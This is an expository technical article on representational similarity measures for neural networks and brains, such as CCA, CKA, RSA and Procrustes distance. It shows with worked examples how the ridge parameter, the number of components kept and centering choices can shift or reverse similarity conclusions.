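# How the settings of representational similarity measures change their conclusions

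## What the measures compute and which settings they leave open

A representational similarity measure is a formula that compares two systems' responses to the same inputs and returns a single number for how alike the responses are. The systems are usually artificial neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units ("neurons") whose connection strengths come from training on data. One of the systems may be a brain, with responses recorded from living neurons or by a scanner. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an essay by the neuroscientist Alex Williams, cites a review that documented well over 30 such methods.

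In machine learning, much of the interest in these measures began with comparing networks to one another. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn similar representations, which layers correspond across networks, and how much the training data matter. Neuroscientists use the same kind of score to rank artificial networks by how closely they resemble a brain region, or to look for corresponding regions across species. For example, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and coworkers compared the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys and humans in a 2008 study, even though the monkey data came from electrodes and the human data from a scanner (described in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023).

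A newer use of these measures is to compare large models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the better a language model predicts text, the more its representation of image captions resembles a vision model's representation of the images. They took this as evidence that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers still dispute whether they are, and much of the dispute is about settings. For example, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists in newer language models as long as the captions are clean and informative.

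### Why neurons have no obvious partners

Suppose an analyst shows a network n images and records the activity of d neurons in one layer. The result is the representation matrix X, with one row for each image and one column for each neuron. A second network, shown the same images, yields a matrix Y with n rows and d′ columns. Row 17 of each matrix holds the response to image 17, but neuron 5 in one network has no special relation to neuron 5 in the other, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and the layers may differ in size. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by shuffling the columns of X. The network is the same for practical purposes, yet subtracting the shuffled matrix from the original almost never gives zero.

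A measure therefore needs an assumption about which differences to ignore. It is invariant to a class of transformations if applying one of them to X or to Y leaves the score unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges the usual classes in a hierarchy. Reordering the neurons is a narrow class. Rotations and reflections, which replace X with XQ for some matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, form a wider one. Each new "neuron" is then a mixture of the old ones, but all distances and angles between the inputs stay the same. Invertible linear maps, which replace X with XA for any invertible A, form a still wider class. They can stretch one direction a thousandfold and shrink another, which changes the distances between inputs, but the set of signals that can be formed as weighted sums of the neurons stays the same.

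Maithra Raghu and coworkers, who proposed SVCCA in 2017, argued that a measure should ignore the widest of these classes of transformation. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and that matrix could include the inverse of A, which would leave the network's output unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues replied with two arguments. The first is a theorem about two representation matrices, X and Y, that have the same shape and at least as many neurons as inputs. If both have rank n, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, some invertible A turns X into Y exactly (when d = n, A is X⁻¹Y). A measure that is invariant to every such A must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third representation. With 1,000 images and 2,000 neurons, an untrained network could get exactly the same score as a trained one. The second argument is that training itself is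 sensitive to stretching. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks with different starting weights have similar largest principal components, the directions of greatest variance. A measure that is invariant to stretching cannot detect this similarity. Kornblith and colleagues preferred measures that are invariant only to rotation and a change of overall scale.

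Others think that a measure should not ignore even rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that many different sets of single-neuron responses have the same geometry if rotation is ignored. Comparing what individual neurons respond to therefore requires a stricter measure.

### The formulas

X and Y are centered unless noted otherwise, so each column has mean zero over the inputs. The symbol ‖M‖ denotes the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

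Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the n inputs. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of dimensions:

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ), with Xwᵢ and Yvᵢ uncorrelated with all earlier pairs

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r

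Some papers average the squares of the ρᵢ instead. CCA is invariant to any invertible linear map, so a direction with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. This makes CCA unreliable when some directions have almost no variance. Regularized CCA adds a constant, the ridge parameter κ, to each variance before dividing by it, which reduces the influence of the low-variance directions.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) deals with the same weakness by discarding the smallest principal components of each matrix. The analyst keeps the largest components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance according to Klabunde and colleagues, and averages the canonical correlations between the two reduced matrices. SVCCA therefore ignores everything in the discarded components, as well as how much variance each retained component explains.

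Centered kernel alignment (CKA) begins with the inputs instead of the neurons. For each network it forms a Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the responses to inputs i and j. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) then compares the two tables, using the matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n (1 being a column of n ones) to do the centering:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

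CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

With inner products as the kernel, CKA becomes linear CKA, which for centered data simplifies to ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖). The simplification uses the identity tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖XᵀY‖², which means that comparing the networks over all pairs of inputs gives the same number as summing squared inner products over all pairs of neurons. Linear CKA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale, but high-variance components dominate the sum. An analyst can also replace the inner product with another kernel, most often the radial basis function (RBF) kernel exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where xᵢ is the response to input i and the width σ controls how much more small distances count than large ones.

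Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience and follows a similar plan. The analyst computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each system, lists the n(n − 1)/2 distances in the same order, and correlates the two lists:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

The original form of RSA uses one minus the Pearson correlation as the distance and compares the lists of distances with Spearman's rank correlation, so only the order of the distances affects the result. RSA and CKA, which researchers routinely treat as separate tools, become formally equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centering step, as The Transmitter explains.

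Procrustes distance rotates one representation onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

The square of the Procrustes distance equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …), where the sᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY. This formula also works when the two networks differ in size. Rotating or reflecting either matrix does not change the distance, and neither does rescaling it if the analyst first divides each matrix by its norm. Unlike CKA or CCA scores, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Williams and colleagues connect it to CCA through a parameter α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the comparison is an angular version of Procrustes distance, at α = 0 it depends on the canonical correlations, and values in between give CCA with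 ridge regularization.

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) drops most of the geometry. For each input i, let N(i) be the k inputs closest to it in the first network and N′(i) the k closest in the second:

mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

The score depends only on which items are among the k nearest neighbours, not on their order or distance. Huh and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since the precise similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be worth matching.

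The soft matching distance of Khosla and Williams goes back to single neurons. Write xᵢ and yⱼ now for columns, the responses of one neuron to all n inputs:

d(X, Y)² = min Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² over all transport plans P

A transport plan is a table of non-negative weights whose rows each sum to 1/d and whose columns each sum to 1/d′. Khosla and Williams compare it to shipping goods between warehouses. Each of the d neurons in the first network holds an equal share of the stock, and each of the d′ neurons in the second must receive an equal share. The best plan minimizes the total dissimilarity between connected neurons, weighted by the amount shipped between them. If the networks have the same number of neurons, this plan is a one-to-one matching. Otherwise, some neurons have to split their share among several partners. Reordering the neurons does not change the measure, but rotation can.

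An example that Muttenthaler and colleagues use to contrast regression with RSA also shows how much these measures can disagree. One network carries signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in the remaining 1%, and another network does the reverse. If each network has 100 neurons and the two signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, CCA finds both signals in both networks and returns 1. Linear CKA returns (99 × 1 + 1 × 99) / (99² + 1²), or about 0.02. Soft matching can pair only two of the hundred neurons with a partner that carries the same signal. SVCCA differs from CCA only in its deletion step, but with a 99% threshold that step keeps only A from the first network and only B from the second, so SVCCA returns 0.

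### What the analyst has to fill in

The table lists the main settings. Some are numbers the analyst chooses, and others are software defaults.

| Setting | Measures with this setting | What the analyst decides | Published choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components kept | SVCCA | Share of the variance that the retained components must explain | Usually 99% |
| Ridge parameter κ | Regularized CCA | Constant added to each variance; zero gives plain CCA | Williams and colleagues test the related α at 0, 0.5 and 1 |
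| Centering | Procrustes, soft matching, RSA, and mKNN with cosine distance; CCA, SVCCA and CKA assume it | Whether to subtract each feature's mean, and whether to rescale afterwards | RSA in its original form omits it |
| Kernel width σ | CKA with an RBF kernel | Distance at which two inputs stop counting as similar | A fraction of the median distance, in Kornblith and colleagues |
| Neighbour count k | mKNN | Size of each input's neighbourhood | 10, in Huh and colleagues |
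| Transport regularization ε | Soft matching with an entropic term | How widely to spread each neuron's matches | None in the definition by Khosla and Williams |
| HSIC estimator | CKA | Biased, unbiased or low-bias formula | The biased formula is the most common |
| Number and choice of inputs | All | How many inputs, and from which source | 1,000 scene photographs, or 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, in Huh and colleagues |

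Two papers can both report "linear CKA" but calculate it differently, because HSIC has more than one estimator. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe three. The oldest is the formula given above, which gives values that are too high when there are few inputs. A later one sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and adds correction terms, which makes the estimate of HSIC unbiased. A third uses only the entries below the diagonal of the centered matrices and has low bias. CKA computed with the unbiased estimator is called debiased CKA, and it can be slightly negative. Despite its name, it is not fully unbiased, because CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is not in general unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, although one does exist for a distance built from the same quantities.

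Other settings are not part of the formulas. In brain experiments, the equipment limits how many neurons the researcher can record. Comparing two whole networks also requires a rule for combining the scores for different pairs of layers into one, and Huh and colleagues take the highest.

### Common shifts and reversals

A setting can change a similarity score without changing the conclusion drawn from it. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers often read these measures on an ordinal scale, concluding, for example, that network A is more like B than like C. This conclusion depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose A scores 0.70 with B and 0.60 with C. If a new setting lowers both scores by 0.2, they become 0.50 and 0.40, and A is still more like B. If it lowers the first by 0.2 but the second by only 0.05, they become 0.50 and 0.55, which reverses the conclusion.

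Suppose the first comparison scores u and the second scores v, with u larger than v, and changing a setting adds Δu to the first score and Δv to the second. The order flips exactly when Δv − Δu exceeds u − v. A flip therefore depends on the difference between the two shifts and the initial gap between the scores, not on the size of either shift alone. Here, "reversal" means either such a flip or a change in the sign of a trend across many systems.

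The chance baseline, the average score for unrelated data, gives an example of each kind of shift. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the baseline for mKNN is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01 for every pair of networks, whatever their widths, so changing k or n moves the baseline equally for all of them. For ordinary CKA, the baseline grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the network's width. Using fewer inputs therefore raises the baseline more for wide networks than for narrow ones, which alone can change a ranking that includes both.

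Changing a setting can shift scores unevenly without reversing the conclusion. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) maps how closely different people's brain responses to scenes agree, region by region. Replacing Pearson with Spearman correlation in the RSA step barely changed the map, and the old and new values correlated at 0.99. Replacing RSA with CKA raised the scores in one visual area and lowered them in another, but the values still correlated at 0.91 and the same regions stood out. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), the relation between how similar two models are and how they behave together keeps the same direction under four variants of CKA.

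However, robustness in one comparison is weak evidence of robustness in another. Huh and colleagues found that most measures rank 78 vision models in much the same way, but their early attempts to show convergence with CKA produced only a very weak trend, so they switched to mKNN. Their mKNN result is also sensitive to the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison of language and vision models with about a million captioned images instead of 1,024 and finds a much weaker trend. The trend is still in the same direction, but the claim of convergence loses most of its support.

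Common shifts do harm claims about the level of a score. If someone calls two networks "highly similar" because their CKA is 0.9, a different estimator or a larger set of inputs may lower that score without changing any ranking. Checking a claim about order requires recomputing every comparison under the new setting, because rerunning a single pair gives the change in that pair's score (Δu) but not the change in the score it is ranked against (Δv).

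## Regularization strength and the number of components kept

CCA, regularized CCA and linear CKA all add up how well each principal component of one network matches each principal component of the other. They differ in how much the variance a component explains affects its weight in the sum. The ridge parameter κ and the SVCCA cutoff both change this weighting, and adjusting either can reverse a conclusion about which of two networks is closer to a third.

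### From CCA to CKA in one formula

A principal component of X has a pattern and a variance. The pattern uᵢ is a vector of length 1 with one entry per input, recording which inputs push the component up and which push it down. The variance λᵢ records how strongly they do so. Write vⱼ and μⱼ for the patterns and variances of Y. The squared inner product ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two components respond to the inputs in the same way and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote both measures in these terms. For two networks of equal width d, and with CCA in the version that averages squared correlations,

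CCA = Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / d

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

where the sums in the numerators run over all pairs of components. CCA counts every match equally. In CKA, a match between two components of variance 100 counts 10,000 times as much as a match between two components of variance 1.

Regularized CCA lies between these two. It looks for weights w and v that maximize

(Xw)ᵀ(Yv) / ( √(‖Xw‖² + κ‖w‖²) · √(‖Yv‖² + κ‖v‖²) )

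which is an ordinary correlation when κ = 0. If w is a unit vector along component i, then ‖Xw‖² = λᵢ, so the denominator contains λᵢ + κ where plain CCA has λᵢ. A component whose variance is far above κ hardly notices the difference, while one far below κ loses most of its influence. Kornblith and colleagues show that solving for all the components together amounts to multiplying each pattern uᵢ by √(λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)) and then comparing as in plain CCA. The sum of the squared regularized correlations is

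Σ [λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)] · [μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ)] · ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

A direction of variance λ therefore has the weight λ/(λ + κ), which is one half when λ = κ.

This sum shrinks towards zero as κ grows, even for identical networks, so it needs normalizing, for example by dividing it by √Σ(λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))² · √Σ(μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ))². As κ goes to 0, every weight goes to 1 and the result is CCA. As κ goes to infinity, every weight goes to 0, but κ · λ/(λ + κ) goes to λ. The factors of κ cancel between numerator and denominator, leaving linear CKA. The two networks can also have different values of κ. If κ is zero for Y and goes to infinity for X, a slightly different normalization gives the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

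Kornblith and colleagues derived this in an appendix, but they advised against intermediate values of κ for exploratory comparison because someone would then have to choose κ. Cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts held-out data, takes a lot of computation and makes the score depend on the number of inputs. A well-chosen κ improves the mapping from one network to another, but they wanted to measure similarity, and they argued that tuning κ makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. Their practical objection is fair, but using CKA is also a choice of κ, since it amounts to setting κ to infinity.

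Another problem is that κ has units. If an analyst multiplies both networks' responses by 10, their variances rise a hundredfold while κ stays the same, so the score moves towards the CCA end, although CCA and CKA themselves do not change. The effect of a given κ also depends on whether a program computes variance as a sum over the inputs or as an average. With 1,000 inputs, κ = 1 in a program that sums is equivalent to κ = 0.001 in one that averages.

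### A worked reversal

Suppose network X has three components with variances 100, 1 and 1. The strong component follows the brightness of each photograph, and the two weak ones follow whether it shows an animal and whether it was taken indoors. Networks Y and Z also have variances 100, 1 and 1. Y shares only the brightness component with X. Z shares the animal and indoor components with X, and its strong component follows something unrelated. All other pairs of components are uncorrelated.

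A strong component has weight a = 100/(100 + κ), and a weak one has weight b = 1/(1 + κ). Y scores a²/(a² + 2b²) against X, and Z scores 2b²/(a² + 2b²).

| Setting | Y against X | Z against X |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 (CCA) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| κ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| κ = 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| κ = 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| κ = 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| κ → ∞ (linear CKA) | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| SVCCA, 98% of variance | 1 | 0 |
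| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 99.9% of variance | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The order reverses where a² = 2b², at κ of about 0.42. Raising κ from 0.1 to 1 therefore reverses the conclusion, though either value would look normal in a methods section.

SVCCA replaces the smooth weight λ/(λ + κ) with a step that is 1 for the components the analyst keeps and 0 for the rest. The strong component of X holds 100/102 of the variance, or 98.04%. A 98% threshold keeps only that component, so Y matches X perfectly and Z does not match X at all. A 99.9% threshold keeps all three components and gives plain CCA. The usual threshold of 99% keeps two, which makes the result partly arbitrary because the two weak components have equal variance. The software may keep either of them, or any mixture, and Z's score depends on whether it keeps the same one in X and in Z. The exact tie comes from the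 round numbers in this example, but a small change in the data can also reorder components with nearly equal variances.

Some researchers fix the number of components instead of the share of variance. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, keep the top ten from each system and call the result CCA. The share of variance retained then differs between networks. If the share is fixed instead, the number of components differs, and a network dominated by one strong component may keep only that one. The score then depends on whether the other network's retained components contain that single pattern, so a high score is easy to get if the other network keeps fifty.

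### Other ways to set the weights

Ari Morcos, Maithra Raghu and Samy Bengio proposed projection-weighted CCA in 2018 to avoid a hard cutoff. It keeps all the canonical correlations ρᵢ but averages them with unequal weights:

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical variable, the weighted sum of X's neurons that CCA found, and xⱼ is the response of neuron j. A canonical variable that overlaps strongly with many neurons gets more weight. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the inner products and the ρᵢ turns the formula into linear regression of X on Y. In the example, the squared version gives Y 0.98 and Z 0.02, while the original gives roughly 0.8 and 0.2. The original's exact figures depend on how X's variance is spread over its neurons, because projection-weighted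 CCA is not invariant to rotation.

Williams and colleagues move from CCA (α = 0) to Procrustes distance (α = 1) by partial whitening. Whitening rescales every component to the same variance, and α mixes the whitened data with the original:

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

A component's standard deviation changes from √λ to α√λ + (1 − α). They then rotate one network's representation onto the other's as usual. They note that α usually has to be above zero in practice, because some components have almost no variance and whitening would inflate them enormously.

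In the example, partial whitening turns the standard deviations 10, 1 and 1 into 1 + 9α, 1 and 1. The ranking of Y and Z flips at α of about 0.05. Taking the cosine of the angular distance as the score, Y scores 0.94 and Z scores 0.06 at α = 0.5, close to their Procrustes scores of 0.98 and 0.02 at α = 1. The gap between the two scores is smaller under Procrustes than under CKA because Procrustes sums the singular values of XᵀY, whereas CKA sums their squares.

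The meaning of α also varies between papers. The later *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) describes the approach as a mixture of the covariance matrix and the identity, with weights 1 − α and α. That version is equivalent to κ = α/(1 − α), and at α = 1 it gives linear CKA instead of Procrustes. Its ranking of Y and Z flips at α of about 0.30. At α = 0.1, Y is the closer network under the original definition of partial whitening, but Z is closer under the later one.

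Kornblith and colleagues tested how well measures with different weightings match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each from different starting weights. For every layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for SVCCA with a 99% threshold, 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA and 10.6% for plain CCA. None of the other SVCCA thresholds they tried revealed the layer structure. Averaging the canonical correlations instead of their squares lowered plain CCA's success rate to 1.4%.

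This result supports favouring high-variance directions, although CCA also has a separate weakness when d approaches n. The same paper found more mixed results when it repeated the test on Transformers, the design behind most language models, using 75,804 word tokens. All the measures did reasonably well there. The paper tests representations from four points within each sublayer, and CCA was more accurate than linear CKA at three of them, by 95.2% to 73.6% at the last. One of the four points comes right after a step that only rescales the network's channels. That step raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6% and left CCA's at 87.8%, since CCA ignores such rescaling. The variances therefore carry information about which layer is which, but how much they help or hurt depends on the network and on where in the layer the representation is taken.

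### Similarity as agreement between readouts

Harvey and colleagues give these weights a meaning that does not depend on geometry. Take a target z, a list of n values such as "animal or not" for each photograph, and look for the weighted sum of neurons Xw that best reproduces it. Neuroscientists use such a linear readout as a simple model of what the next brain area could extract. The weights w maximize the match between Xw and z, minus a penalty:

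penalty = ½ (a‖Xw‖²/n + b‖w‖²)

The first term penalizes large outputs, much like a limit on energy. The second penalizes large weights, as when strong synapses take many resources to build and maintain. The best readout of the same target is also computed from Y, and the inner product of the two readouts is averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance. After normalization, a penalty on output alone (a = 1, b = 0) gives the mean squared canonical correlation, and a penalty on weights alone (a = 0) gives linear CKA. Using both penalties gives regularized CCA with κ = b/a, when variances are computed as averages over the inputs.

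On this reading, κ sets how heavily large weights are penalized relative to large outputs, which resolves the paradox in the example. Brightness has a standard deviation of 10 in X and the animal signal has a standard deviation of 1, so reading out the animal signal at the same strength takes weights ten times as large. If large weights aren't penalized, X and Z support the same readouts for two of X's three signals, and Z is the better match. If they are penalized heavily, the readouts carry little besides brightness, and Y is the better match. Each answer is correct for a different kind of reader, and the two representation matrices don't determine which reader matters. A researcher who fits an unpenalized linear decoder to plenty of clean data is at the CCA end, while a downstream neuron with weak synapses and a noisy output is plausibly nearer the CKA end.

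The averaging also assumes that all targets are equally likely. If only the animal and indoor labels are of interest, then for every finite κ ≥ 0, the readouts from X and Z agree exactly and the readout from Y is zero. A researcher who knows what the representation is for can therefore sometimes compare representations without having to settle on a value of κ. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing on a fixed target when the work starts from a specific hypothesis.

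Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) had already built a distance on a similar idea in *GULP*. It measures how far apart the ridge regression predictions from two networks can be. They answer the objections to regularized CCA by arguing that prediction gives the regularization strength κ a clear interpretation, and that being able to tune κ is an advantage because different values show a collection of networks at different resolutions. In their experiments, larger values produced coarser clusters. They also rescale every network to a total variance of 1 first, which removes the problem of units.

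Changing κ is only partly like changing a map's resolution. A coarser map should merge neighbours into larger groups without changing which networks are near each other, but changing κ can reverse which of two networks is nearer to a third. In the example, after rescaling to total variance 1, the order flips at κ of about 0.004. A map at κ = 0.01, the setting Boix-Adserà and colleagues used for one of their maps of image networks, would place X nearer to Y, while a map at 0.001 would place it nearer to Z. At κ = 0, two networks also count as identical if any invertible linear transformation relates them, but with even a tiny κ above zero, that transformation must be a rotation or reflection.

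### What a high or low CKA implies

A researcher who reports only linear CKA may want to know what it guarantees about the other measures. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that a linear CKA close to 1 forces a good Procrustes match. Let c be the CKA between X and Y, and rescale X so that its Gram matrix has the same norm as that of Y. After the best rotation of the rescaled X, the squared error that remains is at most

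√(2r(1 − c)) · ‖YYᵀ‖

where r, the rank of the difference between the two rescaled Gram matrices, is at most the sum of the two networks' widths. The error therefore goes to zero as c goes to 1. Ridge regression can use the same scaling and rotation, or something better, so a CKA close to 1 also forces good linear prediction.

The bound in that theorem loosens as r grows, so a linear CKA close to 1 can accompany a much lower Procrustes similarity. If X and Y each have a hundred weak components instead of two, and still share only the strong one, their linear CKA is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. Their Procrustes similarity is 100/200, or 0.5, and a regression of X on Y explains only half the variance. The two Gram matrices already have the same norm, and the squared error after the best rotation is 200, which is exactly what the bound allows. This example is also consistent with Harvey and colleagues'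 result that a small Procrustes distance always implies a small average distance between readouts, but that the converse can fail.

The converse fails for ridge regression. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that use the same two features. The first contains M copies of feature A and one of feature B, and the second contains one copy of A and M of B. Each network divides the outgoing weight of the duplicated feature among its copies, so the next layer receives the same signal and the two networks compute the same function. A linear map predicts each network perfectly from the other, yet their linear CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which goes to zero as M grows. The earlier pair of networks with signals split 99 to 1 is the case M = 99, with a CKA of about 0.02.

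Regularization strength determines how much the duplication affects the score. Ninety-nine copies of a feature with variance 1 form a single component with variance 99, so regularized CCA gives this pair a score of 1 at κ = 0, about 0.80 at κ = 1, and 0.02 in the CKA limit. A small κ is the better choice if the number of copies is an accident of training. But if the copies serve a function, such as making a feature robust to noise in single neurons, a small κ discards a real difference between the networks.

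Yamins and Nayebi prefer to remove the duplicates. Their corrected CKA reduces each network to its distinct features and weights them equally. They prove that the corrected score equals 1 when two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, provided neither contains redundant units and certain technical conditions hold. They also conclude that the choice of metric matters little for such minimal networks when they solve hard enough tasks. This conclusion does not extend to uncorrected CKA, as their own example shows, and they leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal in this sense. The correction also requires knowing which features are distinct. That may be feasible for an artificial network with known weights, but it is much harder for a brain recording, which may miss the neurons carrying the feature that distinguishes two systems.

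## Centering, scaling and outlying points

The formulas for CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance assume centered data. Without centering, each network's representation in effect gains a component that is constant across inputs, with a strength equal to the squared length of the average response. Any two networks with nonzero means share this component, whatever they have learned.

### Column centering and double centering

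Column centering replaces X with HX, where H is the centering matrix from the CKA formula. Double centering works on the Gram matrix instead. It subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds back the mean of the whole table, which amounts to replacing K with HKH. With a linear kernel the two procedures agree, because

HKH = HXXᵀH = (HX)(HX)ᵀ

With other kernels, column centering and double centering can give different results. An RBF kernel depends only on the differences between responses, so column centering leaves it unchanged, but double centering changes it. A program that column-centers the data, applies an RBF kernel and omits the centering matrix H therefore leaves the kernel uncentered.

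Centering can lower a similarity score from about 0.99 to 0. In this example, two networks, X and Y, have two neurons each and receive the same four inputs. The first neuron always gives 3 in both networks. The second gives 1, 1, −1, −1 in X and 1, −1, 1, −1 in Y. Each network's mean has squared length 9, and only its second neuron varies, with unit variance. If a and b are the second neuron's responses in X and Y, then a and b are orthogonal, and the uncentered Gram matrices are 9·11ᵀ + aaᵀ and 9·11ᵀ + bbᵀ. Their inner product is 81 · 16, and the squared norm of each is 81 · 16 + 16, so the uncentered score is 81/82. Centering removes the constant part and leaves aaᵀ and bbᵀ, whose inner product is (aᵀb)² = 0, so the centered score is 0.

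| Measure | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.90 | 0 |
| CCA, averaging squared correlations | 0.50 | 0 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distances compared by cosine | 0.50 | 0 |

CKA is affected most because it squares the variances. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh made the original case for centering in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), which is about choosing a kernel for a classifier. They found that the older, uncentered alignment score correlated poorly with the classifier's performance.

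### When RSA and CKA are the same quantity

The last row of the table may look odd, since subtracting the same vector from every response cannot change the distances between them. For RSA, the missing step is centering the table of distances. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that this step is nearly all that separates the two methods. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs i and j is

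Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

The first term is constant along each row of D and the second along each column, so double centering removes both and HDH = −2HKH. The factor −2 appears for both networks and cancels in the cosine between their centered tables. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, double centering and a cosine comparison is therefore exactly linear CKA.

Without centering, RSA compares two lists of non-negative numbers, and such lists overlap even when the networks are unrelated. In the example, the six distances are 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 in X and 4, 0, 4, 4, 0, 4 in Y, and their cosine is 32/64. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), a shorter paper on the same result, gives a case with three inputs in a plane where the uncentered score is at least 1/3 wherever the points are placed.

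Most RSA studies correlate the two lists of distances instead of taking their cosine. Correlation subtracts one overall mean from each list, while double centering subtracts a separate mean for every row and column. Here both Pearson and Spearman correlation give −0.5, so the same data yield 0.5 without centering, 0 with double centering and −0.5 with correlation. With many inputs following the same two patterns, the correlation approaches 0 but the uncentered cosine stays at 0.5. Williams leaves out rank correlations because they are hard to analyze, and does not settle whether RSA users should center at all.

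### Normalizing each response to unit length

RSA on cosine distances implicitly scales every response to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two unit-length responses is 2 minus twice their cosine, so RSA on cosine distances is equivalent to RSA on squared Euclidean distances between the normalized responses. If the distance matrices are then double-centered and compared by cosine similarity, the result is linear CKA on the normalized responses. The normalization stops inputs with unusually long response vectors from dominating, but it also makes the result depend on the origin. Centering the columns before normalizing therefore changes the score, even though centering alone doesn't change Euclidean distances.

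Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, measured the effect of centering in eight language models. They used the models' word-association behaviour, along with other predictors, to predict the cosine similarity of internal states for held-out nouns. The full set of predictors explained 58.7% of the variance on average with centering and 50.3% without. Adding data from a task in which the model picks the two most related words out of 16 improved the fit by 2.2 percentage points with centering and by 0.4 without, and the gain stayed positive in every model. Free association added only 0.2 points with centering and nothing without. The ranking of the two tasks is therefore the same under both settings, but whether free association adds anything depends on centering.

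Centering can also produce a low average cosine that means little. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centering lowered the average cosine between cluster centers from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in a vision model. The uncentered values do contain a shared offset, but the near-zero values are not good evidence that the clusters spread evenly in all directions. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal length after centering on their own mean, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For a few hundred clusters of similar size and length, the average therefore has to be close to zero.

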